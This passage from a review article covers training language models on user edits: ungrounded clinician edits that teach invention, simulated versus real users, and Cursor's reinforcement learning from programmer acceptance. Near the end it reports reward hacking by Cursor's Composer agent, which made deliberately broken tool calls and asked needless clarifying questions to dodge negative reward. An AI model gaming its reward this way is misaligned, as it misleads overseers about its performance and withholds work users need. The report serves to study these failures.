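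There are signs that the results don't hold for real users' edits. The edits in the experiment nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 to 305 words, which is a lot of typing for a busy clinician. By the language model's own labels, about 28% of the edits to Llama's drafts were ungrounded, or roughly seven per summary. The researchers estimate that over half of the notes in the real data had no ungrounded edits. Training on unfiltered edits may therefore do more damage in this experiment than with a real log.

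### Undoing the unsuitable edits

The filter also relies on GPT-5.5, which compares the draft, the edited version and the patient's earlier notes, then labels every atomic edit. A second step undoes the unwanted edits by removing added text, restoring deleted text or putting the original wording back. In the example of the tired patient, this step would restore "Order blood tests" but keep any improvement the doctor made to the rest of the note.

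Jeong and colleagues ran SFT on the edited summaries with and without the filter. The table shows results for two of the models. The first column measures how well the output matches the clinician's summary in its medical terms. The second gives the share of the output's claims that the earlier notes support, and the third is an overall accuracy score from 1 to 5, converted back from the paper's 0-to-1 scale:

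| Model and training | Match with clinician | Supported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 0.230 | 86.4% | 2.32 |
| Gemma, all edits | 0.359 | 79.9% | 2.14 |
| Gemma, ungrounded edits undone | 0.355 | 87.6% | 3.16 |
| Qwen, none | 0.253 | 90.0% | 3.40 |
| Qwen, all edits | 0.380 | 75.3% | 1.94 |
| Qwen, ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88.0% | 3.32 |

Training on all the edits made the summaries more like the clinician's but less faithful to the notes. Llama showed the same pattern: its match rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy fell from 2.92 to 1.95. Filtering kept nearly all of the improvement in the match and restored most or all of the lost faithfulness. A developer who measured only the match with clinicians would have chosen the model whose summaries contained the most invented content.

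The ungrounded edits caused most of the loss of accuracy and added almost nothing to the match with clinicians. Undoing them moves the training text back towards the model's own draft, but if that alone explained why the model changed less, the improvement in the match with clinicians should have shrunk too, and it hardly did. For Qwen, the researchers also tried undoing only a random share of the ungrounded edits. As the share rose from 0% to 30%, 50%, 75% and 100%, accuracy rose from 1.94 to 2.21, 2.40, 2.72 and 3.32, while the match with clinicians stayed between 0.371 and 0.382.

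A mediocre filter leaves much of the damage in place, because over 40% of the recovery came from undoing the last quarter of the ungrounded edits. Even the 100% figure covers only the edits GPT-5.5 labelled as ungrounded, and its labels agreed with clinicians' judgements in 75% to 80% of cases. When Claude Opus 4.8 labelled and filtered the edits instead, Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 2.85.

For Qwen and Llama, a stricter filter that also undid personal edits gave the best faithfulness to the notes but a smaller gain in the match with clinicians. It is hard to say what this filter removes, because GPT-5.5 agreed with the nurse practitioners on which edits were personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The nurse practitioners were unanimous on only 16.

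Nurse practitioners also compared the finished summaries for ten patients, judging only how well the earlier notes supported them. Compared with the untrained model's summaries, the results were:

| Training | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 5 | 1 | 4 |

Ten patients are too few to choose between the two filters, but the first row agrees with the automatic scores.

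The problem also occurs without edits. When the researchers trained the three models directly on the clinicians' own summaries, each became less faithful to the notes on all three measures. The same could happen with any demonstration that contains facts missing from its prompt. For example, a user's old email that says "I need the draft by five" can teach a model to make up deadlines if the prompt doesn't mention one.

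The training results all come from simulated edits and cover only SFT. Only the 45% estimate and the distinctions between kinds of edit come from real edits. The experiments are good evidence that ungrounded edits can teach a model to invent things, but they don't measure how often this happens to companies that train on their own logs. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes the clinicians had at the time, so some facts may look ungrounded only because the record is incomplete.

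### When a simulated user stands in for a person

Gao et al. and Misra et al. also relied on simulated users, and even the preferences were artificial. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj et al. (2026) tested how far such a set-up can be trusted. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulated users and then gave them to real people.

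One simulated user was a language model told to play a person who wants a certain thing, which is the usual method. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what real people typed in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. In each case, the assistant held conversations of up to five turns with the simulated user, and model judges scored the conversations. Reinforcement learning then trained the assistant to earn higher scores.

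For the final test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100 in simulated conversations, followed by the win rate over the untrained assistant among real people:

| Assistant trained against | Score with role-playing user | Score with user model trained on real messages | Win rate with people |
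|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User model trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training an assistant with a model playing the user raised its score with that model by 20 points, but real people couldn't tell the difference. The researchers attribute this to role-playing models being too predictable. Real people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed, so an assistant trained on tidy conversations has to handle situations that its training didn't cover.

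On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a newer 32-billion-parameter one brought no significant improvement. But enlarging the user model trained on real messages from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% to 75%. The advantage of training on real messages was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing and editing, and too small to detect for mathematics and coding.

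The study with people included only the simplest kind of role-playing user. On WildBench, assistants did better after training with role-players that started from a real person's first message or had a personality such as "impatient". These assistants might also have beaten the untrained assistant in the study with people, though they did worse on WildBench than the assistant trained with the user model based on real messages.

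This failure was hard to see without testing on people, which is worrying for research on edits. Misra and colleagues checked their results by switching to another simulated editor with the same preferences. In similar tests by Suh and colleagues, the assistant trained with the simplest role-player looked like a clear success. It also scored about 17 to 20 points above the untrained assistant when it talked to the other role-players, and 12 points above it even with the user model trained on real messages.

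The comparison is inexact because people here chose between replies rather than editing them. But it suggests that a large drop in a simulated user's edit cost is a reason to run a test with people, not an estimate of how much work they will save.

### Which way the error goes

Simulated users often make a system look better than it is. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users do the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent helps a customer. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and rarely showed frustration. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated users than with people, and got more positive feedback from them.

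With edits, the error can go the other way. People edited CIPHER's summaries far less than Gao and colleagues' simulated user did. Much of this gap may arise because Gao and colleagues instructed GPT-4, which played the user, to make the text fit a stated preference. A person with the same preference may decide that the summary is good enough. Simulated edits can therefore overstate how much effort a method saves and how much it could learn about a user from a real edit log.

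Changing the average amount of editing wouldn't be enough to fix this. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap in the range of behaviour. The simulated users lacked some habits of real users and had others that real users don't. Its first attempt to close the gap combines two simulators with different weaknesses. How closely simulated users match real ones also depends on what is measured. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) put people and simulated users in nearly identical conversations and found that their behaviour was consistent in some respects and significantly different in others.

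Simulated editors leave out two things that matter for the methods in earlier sections, the first of which is outside information. Nothing prompted Gao and Misra's simulated users to add facts from elsewhere, so the experiments could not have shown whether the method teaches a model to invent facts when it learns from ungrounded edits.

The second is which changes users skip. Misra's partial editors skipped some of their preferences at random, so every preference still appeared somewhere in the log. A real user probably skips the tedious changes. If she always fixes a wrong greeting but never reorganises a long report, her edits contain no evidence of how she wants reports structured, so neither SFT nor DPO can learn that preference from them.

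A company with a log of real edits could train a simulated editor on it, much as Suh and colleagues trained theirs on real messages. This would probably improve the simulation, but the editor would also copy ungrounded edits. If it learned to add haemoglobin values, for example, it would have to make them up.

### Learning from what programmers accept

Some companies train on their users' reactions instead of simulated ones. Code editors are well suited to this because they make frequent suggestions and record which ones the programmer keeps. The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, has described two such systems. It reported the results itself and has published no error margins.

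The first system, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which she accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

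$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is worth 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance is worth −0.15. The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance exceeds 25%. (The reward in actual use also takes account of the suggestion's length and of later suggestions elsewhere in the code.)

The reinforcement learning update is only correct for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before taking the next training step. This takes one and a half to two hours.

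The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the second figure is a relative change, as it seems to be, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to ignore. For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject 49 instead of 70. This is a real benefit, but it shows that the model learned when not to make a suggestion, not necessarily that it writes better code.

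An acceptance rate depends on which suggestions the software shows, so a developer could raise it by hiding more of them. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that users accept about 30% of the suggestions shown by JetBrains' cloud-based code completion, similar to the 27.5% reported for GitHub Copilot in 2022. But JetBrains shows only a third of the completions that still fit the code by the time they are ready. Counting the hidden ones, users accept about 10%.

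JetBrains therefore uses a second measure, the ratio of completed code. *Mellum* (2025), which describes the company's completion models, defines it as the share of all code in the editor that came from completion. Hiding most suggestions would improve the acceptance rate but lower this ratio. Neither measure shows whether the code works. *Control Models* cites earlier research in which developers often accepted a suggestion and put off checking it.

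### Learning from what programmers keep

Cursor's second system comes closer to learning from edits. Composer is an agent that makes larger changes to a program. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they train it on users' responses. In each round, which takes about five hours, they collect billions of tokens of interactions, turn the responses into rewards, update the model and check it on standard tests before release. They prefer training on real responses to simulation because, they say, simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person using it.

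In a comparison with live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also came 10.3% faster, which might itself have made users less dissatisfied. These gains are far smaller than the reductions in editing reported with simulated users. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the measures and starting points differ, though real products tend to improve in small steps.

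The model also learned ways to increase its reward without helping users. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first excluded examples with incorrect tool calls from training. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The amount of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward. A writing assistant trained to reduce edit cost could similarly learn to ask the user about every difficult email and draft only the easy ones, if the cost counted only the drafts it produced.

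Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, because people who want to finish their work will object. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as endless questions, but less convincing for code that looks right and breaks a month later, because by then the user has kept the code and the model has received its reward.

Rewarding accepted text handles ungrounded edits better than SFT on edited text, because it never trains the model to reproduce the doctor's "Haemoglobin 9.8". The model only receives a low reward for its own draft, and if it invents a value, the doctor can reject it. But if she signs the note without checking, the model is rewarded for a convincing invention, and the log contains no edit for a filter to undo. Users can also deliberately give the system misleading feedback.

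Both of Cursor's systems pool reactions from all their users, so they learn what programmers in general will accept and can't adapt to one person's taste. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work. A single user would provide far fewer reactions, and the researchers write that even with their current data the signal is noisy and the model needs large batches to improve.
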